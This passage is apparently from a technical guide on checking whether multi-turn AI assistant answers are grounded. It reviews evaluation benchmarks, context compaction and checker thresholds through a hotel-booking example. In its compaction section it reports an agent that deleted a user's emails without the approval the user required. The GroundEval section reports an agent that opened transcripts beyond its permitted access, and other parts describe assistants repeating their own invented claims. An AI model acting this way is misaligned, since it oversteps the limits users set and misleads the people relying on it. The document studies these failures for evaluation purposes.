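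The stored verdicts also help a developer find where an error began. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, inserted errors into records of AI agents' work and asked models to detect them and name the earliest faulty step. Even detection was hard. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, counting "uncertain" as half right. In the breakfast example, the stored verdicts point to turn 1 only because the checker caught the claim when it first appeared.

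### Whether earlier answers count as evidence

There is good reason to let a checker use the assistant's earlier turns, since some follow-ups make no sense without them. In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, the user asks for references and then writes, "The second one is not working." Only the assistant's list shows which reference the user means. The assistant also creates things during a conversation, such as a draft email to reception, and the draft is the best evidence for a claim about what it contains.

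The objection to counting the assistant's earlier answers as support is that it could then use its own inventions as evidence. Suppose the assistant says without any support that breakfast is free, then repeats the claim in four later answers. Only the first of the five claims would count as ungrounded, so the share of its claims that pass the check would rise with each repetition.

Checking "I said X" separately from "X" resolves most of the difficulty. An earlier answer is evidence of what the assistant said and how it worded it, but not evidence that what it said is true. If an earlier answer is the only support for "Breakfast is included, as I said", the claim that the assistant said so is grounded and the claim that breakfast is included is not. A checker that gives the whole sentence one verdict should fail it.

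Existing checkers treat earlier turns differently. Arize's *Hallucination* evaluator receives the assistant's earlier turns but doesn't count them as independent evidence. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support assistants that use tools, has a detector that reads the whole dialogue, judges only the last reply, and accepts only the user's statements and tool results as support. By contrast, the main prompt in Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues' *HalluDetect* (2025) instructs the checker that the history never contains inconsistencies. A checker following this instruction literally would treat the invented breakfast as a fact in turn 2.

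A user can also repeat a claim the model invented, for example by replying, "Great, what time is the free breakfast?" This reply doesn't support the claim that breakfast is free, under the same rule that guests' statements count as evidence about themselves but not about the hotel.

The software can keep tool results in its own log, which is a much better source than the assistant's paraphrase. Without that log, there is a practical argument for keeping old answers, because an earlier answer may be the only trace of a tool result that has dropped out of the model's context.

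### How much of the conversation the checker needs

A developer can give the checker the latest turn, the full transcript, a summary, or a few earlier turns selected by a search. The table shows how each could fail on the hotel's second answer, assuming the checker always receives the system prompt and the cancellation document.

| Input | €20 for late check-out | Deadline "still Wednesday" | Breakfast |
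|---|---|---|---|
| Latest turn only | False alarm, because the membership is missing | Unclear, because "it" could mean anything | Caught, but "as I said" is impossible to check |
| Full transcript | Passes | Missed if the checker relies on the old date | Missed if the checker trusts the assistant's remark |
| Summary | False alarm if the summary omits the membership | Missed if the summary lists Wednesday as a fact | Missed if the summary lists breakfast as a fact |
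| Retrieved turns | False alarm if a search for "late check-out" doesn't find the membership | Missed if a search for "cancellation" finds turn 1 but not the change of date | Missed if the turns have lost their role labels |

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices on a related task. Its judges decided whether an assistant had properly used what it knew about a user, for example by following a preference that still applied and ignoring one the user had since changed. The conversations averaged about 27 turns, and each correct response had a matching response with one deliberate error.

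| What the judge received | Errors recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Latest request only | 47% | 22% |
| Six preceding turns | 57% | 31% |
| Full history | 56% | 13% |
| Full history with the relevant turns highlighted | 59% | 13% |
| Relevant turns only | 57% | 24% |

The error column and the full-history false alarm rate are averages for the four judges with published results. The other false alarm rates cover all five judges.

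Cutting the history to six turns hardly changed how many errors the judges recognised, but it more than doubled the false alarms. In a separate test on 50 of the conversations, deleting the turns that contained the relevant preference raised the false alarm rate by 55.2 points, compared with 2.0 points when the same number of unrelated turns were deleted. Similarly, in the hotel example, rejecting €20 is reasonable if the checker never receives "I'm a member".

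Even with perfect retrieval, when the judges received exactly the relevant turns, they raised nearly twice as many false alarms as with the full history. The surrounding conversation may help a judge work out whether a remark still applies.

When given the full history, the four judges recognised only 26% to 77% of the responses that used an outdated preference, though the sample was small, with 31 such responses. These judges weren't checking claims against documents, so the rates may not apply to a grounding check.

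Shortening a conversation can remove the turn that changed a fact. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *TPBench*, call this "turning-point eviction". In their example, a user asks for a hotel in the east and later sets a limit of $50, and the shortened conversation keeps the hotel request but drops the limit. They gave a model shortened dialogues and asked it for the user's original goal, the current value of a detail that had changed, or both. Deleting the turn with the update sharply lowered accuracy on the current value, while deleting a matched irrelevant turn made no difference.

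Different methods were best at preserving the original goal and the current value. Keeping the latest turns tends to save the update but lose the beginning of the conversation, where the hotel guest mentioned being a member.

A sensible default is to give the checker the record of evidence, with replaced facts marked, plus the last exchange in full so that it can work out what the answer refers to. The full transcript should remain available for claims about the conversation as a whole. For example, the claim "You haven't told me your membership number" can't be checked against a summary or a few retrieved turns, because the number might be in a turn they left out.

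### When software compacts the conversation

Many assistants already shorten their own history through compaction. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, the software has a model summarize it, then continues with the summary in place of the original conversation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to side constraints, instructions about how to do a task that still apply in later turns, when a conversation is compacted into a summary. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the constraint.

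A second experiment used six constraints, including one to draft emails but never send them. The agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, could reply or call tools freely. The table gives the share of its responses that complied, excluding those too unclear to judge.

| What the agent received | Complied |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Compacted history | 31.8% |
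| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Compacted history with the constraint added back | 99.7% |

After compaction, the agent behaved almost as if the user had never given the constraint. Adding it back raised compliance from 31.8% to 99.7%, so the agent could follow it. Part of that gain probably came from placing the constraint at the end of a short text, immediately before the new request, since compliance was only 73.4% when the constraint was somewhere in a history of about 100,000 tokens.

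Losses this large may not be typical of every assistant. Wang and colleagues built most of their long histories by joining separate conversations, and the share of constraints that survived varied widely. With one prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of them in long research sessions but 6.7% in joined conversations.

Following instructions is different from grounding an answer in context, and "I'm a member" is a fact rather than an instruction. But a summary of a hotel booking could still omit a passing remark like this. The assistant may then quote €35, and a checker given the same summary can't detect the mistake.

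The checker should therefore work from the original log, not from the assistant's summary. A model wrote the summary too, so it deserves no more trust than an earlier answer. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary dropped the constraint and redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A checker that accepted this as evidence would conclude that the user had asked for the deletions.

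If the log includes the membership but the assistant's summary left it out, an answer of €20 was a lucky guess. To catch such guesses, a developer can also check the answer against the summary, as long as they report which check produced each result.

Wang and colleagues' remedy resembles the record of evidence. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the software attaches after the summary. It reads the previous assistant message only to resolve references such as "do that going forward". The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose to 93% to 96% on multiple-choice tests. A hotel would have to change the prompt, which excludes background facts that don't imply a constraint, such as the guest's membership.

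### HalluDetect: checking one turn at a time

*HalluDetect* checks the answers of a chatbot that advises consumers in India on their legal rights, one turn at a time. It divides a conversation into triples of history, question and answer, and processes each triple in several steps.

The system first retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot used and summarises the conversation history into a "memory". According to the prompt for this step, the memory should include everything the user has said, but only a brief description of the topics the chatbot covered. A language model then lists the statements in the answer that the passages and memory don't support, with a reason for each. A further step scores each statement from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4. Finally, the system merges the results for all the turns and lists repeated errors only once.

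In one example, a user asks about consumer courts in the state of Tripura. The system first flags the name and location of a state commission, its phone numbers, and a closing offer to help. Their respective severity scores are 4, 5 and 1, so the filter removes the offer. This is useful for a chatbot that makes a lot of small talk, but the system then counts only serious errors, not all ungrounded claims.

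Anaokar and colleagues compared it with two checkers designed for single answers, using 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts that averaged about seven turns.

| Checker | Share of flags that were correct | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 80.6% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% |

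*HalluDetect* raises far fewer false alarms, but nearly half of its flags are still wrong. The annotators used its output when they labelled the conversations, which may make the share of errors it caught look too high. The paper doesn't report how many grounded statements passed, so readers can't calculate balanced accuracy.

A multi-turn checker can wrongly flag details that the user supplied earlier. In one case, the chatbot drafted a legal notice with an email address from an earlier user message, and *HalluDetect* flagged the address because it wasn't in the legal documents. Anaokar and colleagues attribute this false alarm to a failure to use the conversation as evidence. The memory step may have contributed, since a summary can easily omit an email address.

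With this design, the checker can flag the hotel's breakfast claim only if the memory summary leaves out the details of the chatbot's answers, as it is supposed to. If the summary includes the claim, it would pass, because the checker treats the history as trustworthy. Correcting the instruction about the history would be more reliable.

*HalluDetect* uses about two and a half times as many tokens as the chatbot. By the paper's estimate, checking a conversation takes 23 minutes at 50 tokens a second, so the method suits stored conversations better than live ones.

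### GroundEval: evidence with a time limit

An operator checking a stored conversation needs to check each answer against only what was available when the model wrote it. A checker that reads the whole transcript could mark the hotel's first answer as wrong because the guest later changed the date to Saturday. It could also judge the answer by a cancellation rule that the hotel introduced a month later.

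Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, makes this limit explicit for agents that search company records. One example question is whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. A report dated 12 March shows the customer was at risk, but an agent that answers "yes" because of that report has used evidence from after 5 March. Flynt calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it matches the expected answer but rests on evidence that was off limits.

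Evidence is valid only if it existed by the date in question and the person's role gave them access to it. The access condition also matters for a hotel, since one guest's booking must never be used to support an answer to another guest.

*GroundEval* doesn't use a language model as a judge. It compares a log of the agent's searches and the documents it opened with a written contract that lists the permitted sources, the time limit and the places the agent has to search. A person reviews the contract beforehand. The score combines a mark for the answer with a mark for the route to it:

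score = (wₐ × answer + wᵣ × route) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the share of the agent's tool calls that broke a rule. If half the calls broke a rule, the agent would keep a quarter of its score. For questions about what someone could have known, wₐ is 0.4 and wᵣ is 0.6.

In one test, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. The agent found that Patty had attended meetings with the people involved. It also opened transcripts that Patty's role couldn't access, and it wrongly answered "yes". *GroundEval* recorded seven violations and a final score of 0.230. That is 0.6 times the route mark of 0.384, so the reported score doesn't seem to include the penalty for violations.

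Flynt also argues that language models are poor judges of such cases. In one example, an agent claimed that a page didn't exist without opening it, but the page did exist. Two models rated the answer 0.9 and 0.85, while *GroundEval* gave it 0. But the models were given only the question and the answer, without the log or any documents. The comparison shows that a checker needs evidence, but it doesn't show how well a language model would do with the same log.

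The time limit is the part of *GroundEval* most worth copying for a hotel assistant. The software can store a timestamp with every document, tool result and message, and remove anything later than the answer before checking it. The rest of *GroundEval* would need additions. Its log includes only evidence that the agent obtained through a recorded tool call, so it would omit the check-in time and the late check-out prices, which are in the system prompt. *GroundEval* also scores structured fields such as yes or no and doesn't test whether a text supports a sentence, so the hotel would still need an ordinary checker to compare "still Wednesday" with the 48-hour rule.

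## How much harder multi-turn grounding is

A checker may flag more of an assistant's claims late in a conversation because the assistant is inventing more or because the checker is making more mistakes. A developer can't tell which from the flag rate alone.

Suppose 10% of the hotel assistant's claims are ungrounded at every turn. A checker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 17% of the assistant's claims. If long conversations lower the checker's specificity to 85%, it flags 21.5%, though the assistant is no worse. The checker would also flag 21.5% if its error rates stayed the same and the assistant's share of ungrounded claims rose to about 16%.

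There is decent evidence that models write more ungrounded claims after the first turn. But later questions often differ from first questions in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the conversation itself. Researchers know much less about whether checkers also get worse in later turns.

### Citations over three turns

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. At each turn, the model under test receives the whole conversation so far and an instruction to cite sources for its factual claims.

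Here, the judge looks up the sources the model chose to cite and tests the claims against them. This differs slightly from the grounding checks described so far, where the model is given a set of documents to stay within. A true claim fails if its citation is wrong, which is reasonable for legal research but would be harsh for a hotel assistant.

For law, research and medicine, one model extracts the cited claims and another searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds. The software fetches the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A model then decides whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either answer is no.

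Two annotators checked ten research answers by hand. The judge matched their agreed labels for 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while the annotators had matched each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. SAFE, an older method that reads only search snippets, matched 81.8% of the content labels.

The 87.9% agreement may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy. At least 75% of the research claims failed for every model that Fan and colleagues ran without web search. If the ten answers were typical of those models, a judge that rejected every claim would also have agreed with the annotators fairly often. Sensitivity and specificity would be more informative than raw agreement.

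Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without web search. The average for GPT-5.2 with reasoning was 38.2% with web search and 53.8% without. GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 85.1%. These averages combine the share of failed claims in three subjects with the share of failed answers in programming, so they don't estimate any single rate.

Web search mostly fixed the bad references. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still weren't supported by their source. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the unsupported share was 51.6%. The remaining errors are therefore largely the kind a grounding check has to catch, where a real source doesn't support the claim.

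All these models date from the second half of 2025. GPT-5.2's average without reasoning was 13 points lower than GPT-5's, so the rates for current models are probably lower still.

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from first answers reappeared in later ones. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 wrong references (20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

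Copied citations probably explain only part of the rise. For Opus 4.5, ten repeated references are few compared with the roughly 1,000 claims the judge could check in the two later turns. However, this count would miss any mistaken idea that carried over without its citation.

The follow-up questions may also be harder. In the legal part, the simulated user is instructed to ask questions that are "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". A more specific question is likely to need a more obscure source, and in a separate experiment Fan and colleagues found that models often guess about obscure works but are more likely to decline questions about works that don't exist. The programming results fit this explanation too. Those conversations tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left fewer chances to invent something, and the rate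 went down. Asking each follow-up question in a fresh conversation, reworded to stand alone, would be a useful control.

### First and later turns in MTRAG

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark closer to the hotel assistant. It has 842 questions across 110 conversations, which average 7.7 turns. Annotators wrote the questions while talking to a working RAG assistant, with documents from Wikipedia, a financial forum, government websites and a cloud provider's technical pages. At each turn, the annotator wrote a question, corrected the set of retrieved passages and repaired the assistant's answer, so each question comes with passages and an answer that a person has approved. The annotators changed the answer on 92% of turns.

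In one experiment, Katsis and colleagues gave nine models the conversation so far and the right passages for each question, so search errors couldn't affect the results. A judge from RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, scored the faithfulness of each answer from 0 to 1.

| Who wrote the answer | First turn | Later turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
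| Command-R+ | 0.83 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.74 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | −0.17 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.82 | 0.58 | −0.24 |

The nine models' scores fell by 14 points on average. The score for the annotators' answers, which people wrote or repaired to be faithful at every turn, fell by only 3 points. If the judge had only become stricter in later turns, the two drops should have been similar. Most of the models' decline therefore seems to come from what they wrote.

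The scores also depend on how well a model identifies unanswerable questions. It gets 1 for saying it can't answer such a question and 0 for trying to answer it. Declining an answerable question also scores 0. GPT-4o averaged only 0.20 on unanswerable questions, so its score would drop in later turns if those turns had more of them.

The published averages limit how much of the drop this effect can explain. About 15% of MTRAG's questions are unanswerable or only partly answerable, and GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the rest. If all of that 15% came after the first turn, GPT-4o must have averaged about 0.81 on the fully answerable later questions, compared with 0.86 on the first ones. The mix of questions could therefore account for at most 7 points of GPT-4o's 12-point drop. For Mixtral 8x22B, the same calculation leaves 16 of 24 points unexplained.

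A live assistant also has to find its passages, which was much harder after the first question. With the best search method, the top five results included 89% of the relevant passages for first questions and 47% for later ones. A model had already rewritten the questions to make sense on their own, so follow-ups that depend on earlier turns, such as "Make it Saturday", shouldn't have been a problem.

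It seems more likely that the first questions were easier to search for than that the rewriting failed. Later questions that had never depended on earlier turns did almost as badly, at 48%, as those that had, at 42%. Annotators started from seed questions, some taken from existing question sets and others written from chosen documents. They then wrote their own, with instructions to vary the type of question and keep moving to new passages. So comparing first and later turns in MTRAG partly means comparing two ways of writing questions.

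The follow-up benchmark has the same problem. For *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose hard questions, one from each of 666 new conversations. Only 8% are first turns, and 28% are unanswerable or partly answerable. When given the right passages, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.65 for faithfulness, while the human-approved answers scored 0.85. The gap is large, but without easier or earlier questions for comparison, we can't conclude that the extra turns caused it.

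Rewriting worked better here. Without it, the search found about 40% of the relevant passages, whether or not a question depended on earlier turns. After a model rewrote the questions to fill in any references to earlier turns, the search found 52% for the dependent questions and 46% for the others. A question that depends on earlier turns therefore needn't be harder to search for once it has been rewritten.

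### SemEval-2026 Task 8

IBM's *MTRAGEval* page describes a competition on multi-turn RAG that the MTRAG team ran for the 2026 edition of SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing. Task A was to find the right passages, Task B to answer from passages the organisers supplied, and Task C to find passages and answer from them. The rankings for B and C used the harmonic mean of three scores. One was faithfulness, and the other two mainly compared the answer with the human-approved one, so a team's rank reflects completeness and relevance as well as grounding.

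The competitors' reports disagree somewhat about later turns. In *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), who came second in Task A, found no clear decline in retrieval as conversations got longer. Their answers did get worse, but the team left faithfulness out of that analysis because they assumed it didn't depend on conversation length, although MTRAG's scores suggest that it may.

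Meng and Ilvovsky (2026) came third in the same task, almost level with Lupart and colleagues. But they report in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that their hardest retrieval cases were concentrated in later turns, especially after the fifth. Their search missed every relevant passage in most of these cases. The share of questions that failed at each turn would be a fairer measure, because a count of hard cases can mislead when few of the test questions come from early turns.

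The winners of Task B showed that answers late in a conversation can be well grounded. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer each question and GPT-4o-mini pick the most faithful answer. The picked answers scored 0.93 for faithfulness with the organisers' judge and 0.98 on the team's own test. The team's test also used GPT-4o-mini, the model that had picked the answers, so its score was bound to be high.

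Part of the high score came from a flaw in the test, which Bondarenko and colleagues point out. Of the 507 questions, 97 were unanswerable, and all 97 came with no passages. Their software could therefore get full marks on those questions by replying "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing. A hotel assistant can't rely on this shortcut, because its search will nearly always return something, such as a page about restaurant opening hours when the guest asked whether the room rate includes breakfast. On the answerable questions, where the shortcut doesn't help, picking answers with the judge rather than at random still raised faithfulness from 0.92 to nearly 1.

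The missing passages may also explain an odd result. Lupart and colleagues' answers scored 0.80 for faithfulness with passages from their own search, but only 0.59 with the correct ones, before any adjustment for unanswerable questions. They suggest that their search and answers worked well together because the same model ranked the passages and wrote from them. But the gap could also arise because the model had no passages in Task B to support its replies to unanswerable questions.

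Faithfulness scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 in Rosenthal and colleagues' tests and 0.86 in Bondarenko and colleagues'. The questions seem to overlap heavily, since Meng and Ilvovsky cite MTRAG-UN as the competition's test set, but the prompts and judges differed. That 24-point gap is twice as large as GPT-4o's decline after the first turn in MTRAG. A difference between one paper's single-turn score and another's multi-turn score could therefore easily be due to the judge.

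### One task in several messages

The clearest evidence that conversation itself makes models perform worse comes from research that isn't specifically about grounding. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (first appeared in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) simulated single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same kinds of task at large scale. Every model they tested did significantly worse in the multi-turn version.

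The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a later run by the same team on newer models. The tasks were code, database queries, actions, descriptions of data, mathematics and summaries. The run compared giving the model all the information in a single prompt with having a simulated user give it out over several messages. Performance dropped by 33% for the newer models when the information was spread over several messages, compared with 39% in the original study. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

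This design deals with the main weakness of HalluHard and MTRAG. The task is the same in both conditions, so a harder follow-up question can't explain the result. But the design still changes two things at once, because a model that gets its information in pieces also has to read its own earlier replies, which may contain guesses. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models tend to answer an unclear question by assuming what the user meant when they should ask, and the first message of a divided task is nearly always unclear.

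A hotel guest might ask "Can I cancel free?" before giving an arrival date. If the assistant guesses a date and gives a deadline based on it, it has put a wrong deadline into the conversation even though the guest made no mistake.

The 33% figure measures task success, which is broader than grounding. A summary can fail because it leaves out a requested topic, even if the source supports every sentence in it. The database query and mathematics tasks hardly involve grounding. So the result makes it more plausible that ungrounded claims also increase when information arrives in pieces, but the size of the drop can't be used to estimate the size of that increase.

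Philippe Laban, who led the research, suspects that models do worse in real conversations than in the simulated ones. The simulated users were simple and never changed their minds, unlike the hotel guest who moves the arrival from Friday to Saturday. When a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise having the model summarise all the requests and starting a new chat from the summary.

### Do checkers miss more?

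No published study seems to give balanced accuracy for the same checkers on matched single-turn and multi-turn grounding, so the available evidence is indirect.

The annotators' answers in Katsis and colleagues' table are meant to be faithful throughout, so the small fall in their score suggests that the judge's false alarms increased slightly at most. In a separate evaluation, people gave a sample of these answers 3.8 out of 4 for faithfulness. Testing whether a judge misses more errors in later turns would require answers with known mistakes at different points in a conversation, not just good answers.

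Checkers raised many false alarms in *PersEvalBench* and in Anaokar and colleagues' tests, which suggests that they can do badly on conversations. But neither study tested its checkers on the same claims in single-turn form, so neither shows how much the multiple turns contributed to the false alarms.

*MultiChallenge*, a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, found that judges given the full history agreed poorly with human raters, so it gives the judge one yes-or-no question for each test item instead. For the hotel's second answer, the question could be "Does the answer put the free-cancellation deadline at 15:00 on Thursday 7 May?" A judge can answer that without reading the conversation, because the person who wrote the question has already worked out the deadline.

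This method is good for a fixed test set, and a team with a few dozen important conversations could copy it in an afternoon. It doesn't help with live answers, because nobody has written the questions in advance. It also suggests that the hard part for the judge is working out from the history what the answer should contain, rather than reading the answer.

The leading checker scored 90.5% on *RAGTruth*, while the best detector reached 72.4% on Qiu and colleagues' records of agents' work. We can infer very little from this gap about the effect of multiple turns, because the two results differ in material, kinds of error, detectors and metrics.

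Even within one set of conversations, later turns differ from early ones in ways that could affect a checker. The checker has more text to read, the subject has usually drifted, and the claims may be more specific. The model's errors may also change, for example from invented facts to outdated ones. If a checker's sensitivity falls from 80% at turn 1 to 65% at turn 8, any of these differences could be the cause, and they need different remedies.

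### A paired experiment

A developer can isolate the effect of turns by giving a checker the same claim and evidence twice, once in a single document and once spread over a conversation of equal length. The correct label is the same both times, so any change in the verdict must come from the presentation or from chance.

Take the guest who moved the arrival to Saturday. The document version would contain these sentences, with other hotel information in between:

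- Check-in is at 15:00.
- Cancellation is free until 48 hours before check-in.
- The guest planned to arrive on Friday 8 May 2026.
- The guest has changed the arrival to Saturday 9 May 2026.

The grounded claim is that free cancellation ends at 15:00 on Thursday 7 May, while the ungrounded one gives Wednesday 6 May. Checking either claim requires every sentence except the third, which is included because it contains an outdated date that a checker could easily use by mistake.

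A single conversation version would mix several effects together, so it is better to change one thing at a time.

| Version | What the checker receives | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One document with every fact in a full sentence | Nothing (the baseline) |
| 2 | The same sentences in the same order, divided among labelled messages | The conversation format |
| 3 | The same as 2, but the guest writes "Make it Saturday instead" | References to earlier turns |
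| 4 | The same as 3, plus an earlier assistant answer that makes the claim under test | Trust in the assistant's own words |

Each version should have the same number of tokens. Role labels and the extra answer in version 4 add tokens, so the developer removes an equal amount of unrelated hotel information. The relevant sentences should also stay about as far apart as before. Otherwise version 2 could look harder only because the check-in time had moved further from the cancellation rule.

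People need to confirm that the label is the same in all four versions. For example, "Make it Saturday" could be ambiguous if the guest has also mentioned a restaurant booking, and low confidence from a checker would then be appropriate. The labelling rule has to state that an assistant's earlier answer isn't evidence for the facts in it, because otherwise people could disagree about the correct label in version 4.

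Prompted judges don't always give the same verdict twice, so the developer should also run version 1 twice. If 5% of verdicts change between two identical runs, then a 5% rate of changed verdicts between versions 1 and 2 isn't evidence that the versions differ.

Pairing also makes the result more precise. Let b be the share of items in a class that the checker gets right only in the document version, and c the share it gets right only in the conversation version. The accuracy on that class then falls by b − c, and with n items, the standard error of the fall is:

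SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Suppose the test has 250 grounded and 250 ungrounded claims, and in each class b is 10% and c is 4%. If the checker is right on 80% of each class in the document version, it is right on 74% in the conversation version. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by 6 points, with a 95% interval of about ± 3.2 points. With different claims for the two versions, the interval would be ± 5.2 points, nearly as large as the drop. The true interval is wider if many of the claims come from the same few conversations.

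Sensitivity and specificity should be reported separately because they may move in opposite directions, most likely in version 4. A checker that treats the assistant's earlier answers as evidence will pass more claims, both supported and unsupported, when those answers contain them. Its sensitivity might fall from 80% to 70% while its specificity rises from 85% to 95%. Balanced accuracy would be 82.5% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that number would conclude that the earlier answer had made no difference.

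The point at which the score drops suggests what to fix. A drop at version 2 means the checker handles transcripts badly, and the software should first turn the conversation into a plain list of facts. If the score drops at version 3, the effort should go into rewriting. If it drops at version 4, the simplest fix is to leave the assistant's old answers out of the checker's input, except when a claim is about what the assistant said. Repeating the test at two lengths, such as 2,000 and 20,000 tokens, would also be useful, since a checker that works on four short messages may fail on forty.

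A similar experiment can test the writer. The hotel could take 200 later questions from its stored conversations and have the assistant answer each one three times: with the real history, with the same history but the assistant's earlier mistakes corrected, and as a standalone question with the same evidence. Comparing the first two shows how much the old mistakes hurt grounding, and comparing the last two shows how much the conversation hurts it even when nothing in it is wrong.

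The checker should receive the evidence in the same form for all three answers, preferably as one document, so that its difficulty with conversations can't affect the comparison. People should also label a sample of answers from each condition, because the checker's error rates could still change if the assistant words its answers differently in a long conversation, for example by using phrases like "as I said" more often, even when the evidence is the same.

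## Setting thresholds and reporting how often a model is ungrounded

A checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90%, about ten points above the best published average on LLM-AggreFact, but most of its flags can still be wrong. Suppose the hotel runs it on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are ungrounded. It flags 45 of the 50 ungrounded claims and 95 of the 950 grounded ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags are right.

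If x is the base rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is:

precision = sens · x / (sens · x + (1 − spec) · (1 − x))

| Base rate | Caught, per 1,000 claims | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

As the assistant improves, a smaller share of the same checker's flags are therefore correct. For half of them to be correct, the checker's false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 4.7% at a 5% base rate, and to 0.9% at a 1% base rate.

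A judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision. When Collot and colleagues compared two safety judges, Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy, but 32% of its flags were correct, compared with 41% of Judge B's.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

A developer can't avoid this trade-off, but can choose a threshold that suits the product. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the expected cost per claim is:

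cost = x · (1 − sens) · M + (1 − x) · (1 − spec) · F

Suppose the hotel's checker gives each claim a suspicion score, and the hotel has measured the checker's errors at three thresholds. A live filter replaces a flagged answer with "Please ask reception", which costs €2 of staff time. An invented claim that the checker misses costs €10 on average, since most do no harm but a few lead to a refund.

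The hotel also audits stored conversations to find guests who got a wrong answer and write to them. A reviewer spends about 100 seconds on each flag, which costs €0.70 whether or not the flag is correct. A miss still costs €10. The table gives the totals for 1,000 claims at a 5% base rate.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Cost of live filter | Cost of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
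| Low | 95% | 80% | 2.5 | 190 | €405 | €191 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 5 | 95 | €240 | €148 |
| High | 70% | 98% | 15 | 19 | €188 | €188 |

The high threshold is best for the filter, although it has the lowest balanced accuracy of the three (84%). The middle one is best for the audit, where a false alarm matters less. A law firm that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should use the low threshold for its filter.

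Without a filter, the 50 inventions expected at a 5% base rate would cost the hotel €500, so all three thresholds save money. At a 1% base rate, the inventions would cost €100 without a filter, while using the middle threshold would cost €208, nearly all of it from false alarms.

If the score is a reliable probability that the claim is ungrounded, the hotel can skip the table and flag any claim with a probability above F / (M + F). For the live filter, that is 2/12, or about 17%. Developers should first test the score's reliability on labelled claims, because a score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability.

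### What to do with a flag

Blocking a flagged answer is the safest response when the flag is correct, but it is also the most annoying one when the flag is wrong. It makes sense for claims about money or deadlines, and much less sense for minor details such as the view.

A gentler option is to rewrite the answer. The software can delete the flagged sentence or ask the model to try again using only the evidence. In the hotel's first reply, deleting "Breakfast is included" leaves a correct answer about the deadline. But each retry is another chance for the checker to miss an invented claim. If every new attempt contains one and the checker misses 10% of them, there is a 27% chance that one passes within three attempts. It seems reasonable to allow one retry, then refuse if the retry is flagged too.

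A warning leaves the decision to the reader, who often can't check the source. Readers can also easily learn to ignore a warning that is wrong two times out of three. A link to the relevant passage would help a lawyer more than a guest.

Sending the flag to a person gives the most reliable decision, but it is slow. Reviewing the 140 flags from the middle threshold would take nearly four hours at 100 seconds each. Human review therefore suits an audit or a legal research service better than a live chat.

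### Correcting a measured rate

In the opening example, the checker flags 14% of claims although only 5% are ungrounded. Anyone who reports the flag rate as the assistant's error rate makes the assistant look almost three times as bad as it is. Rearranging the earlier equation for the measured rate gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

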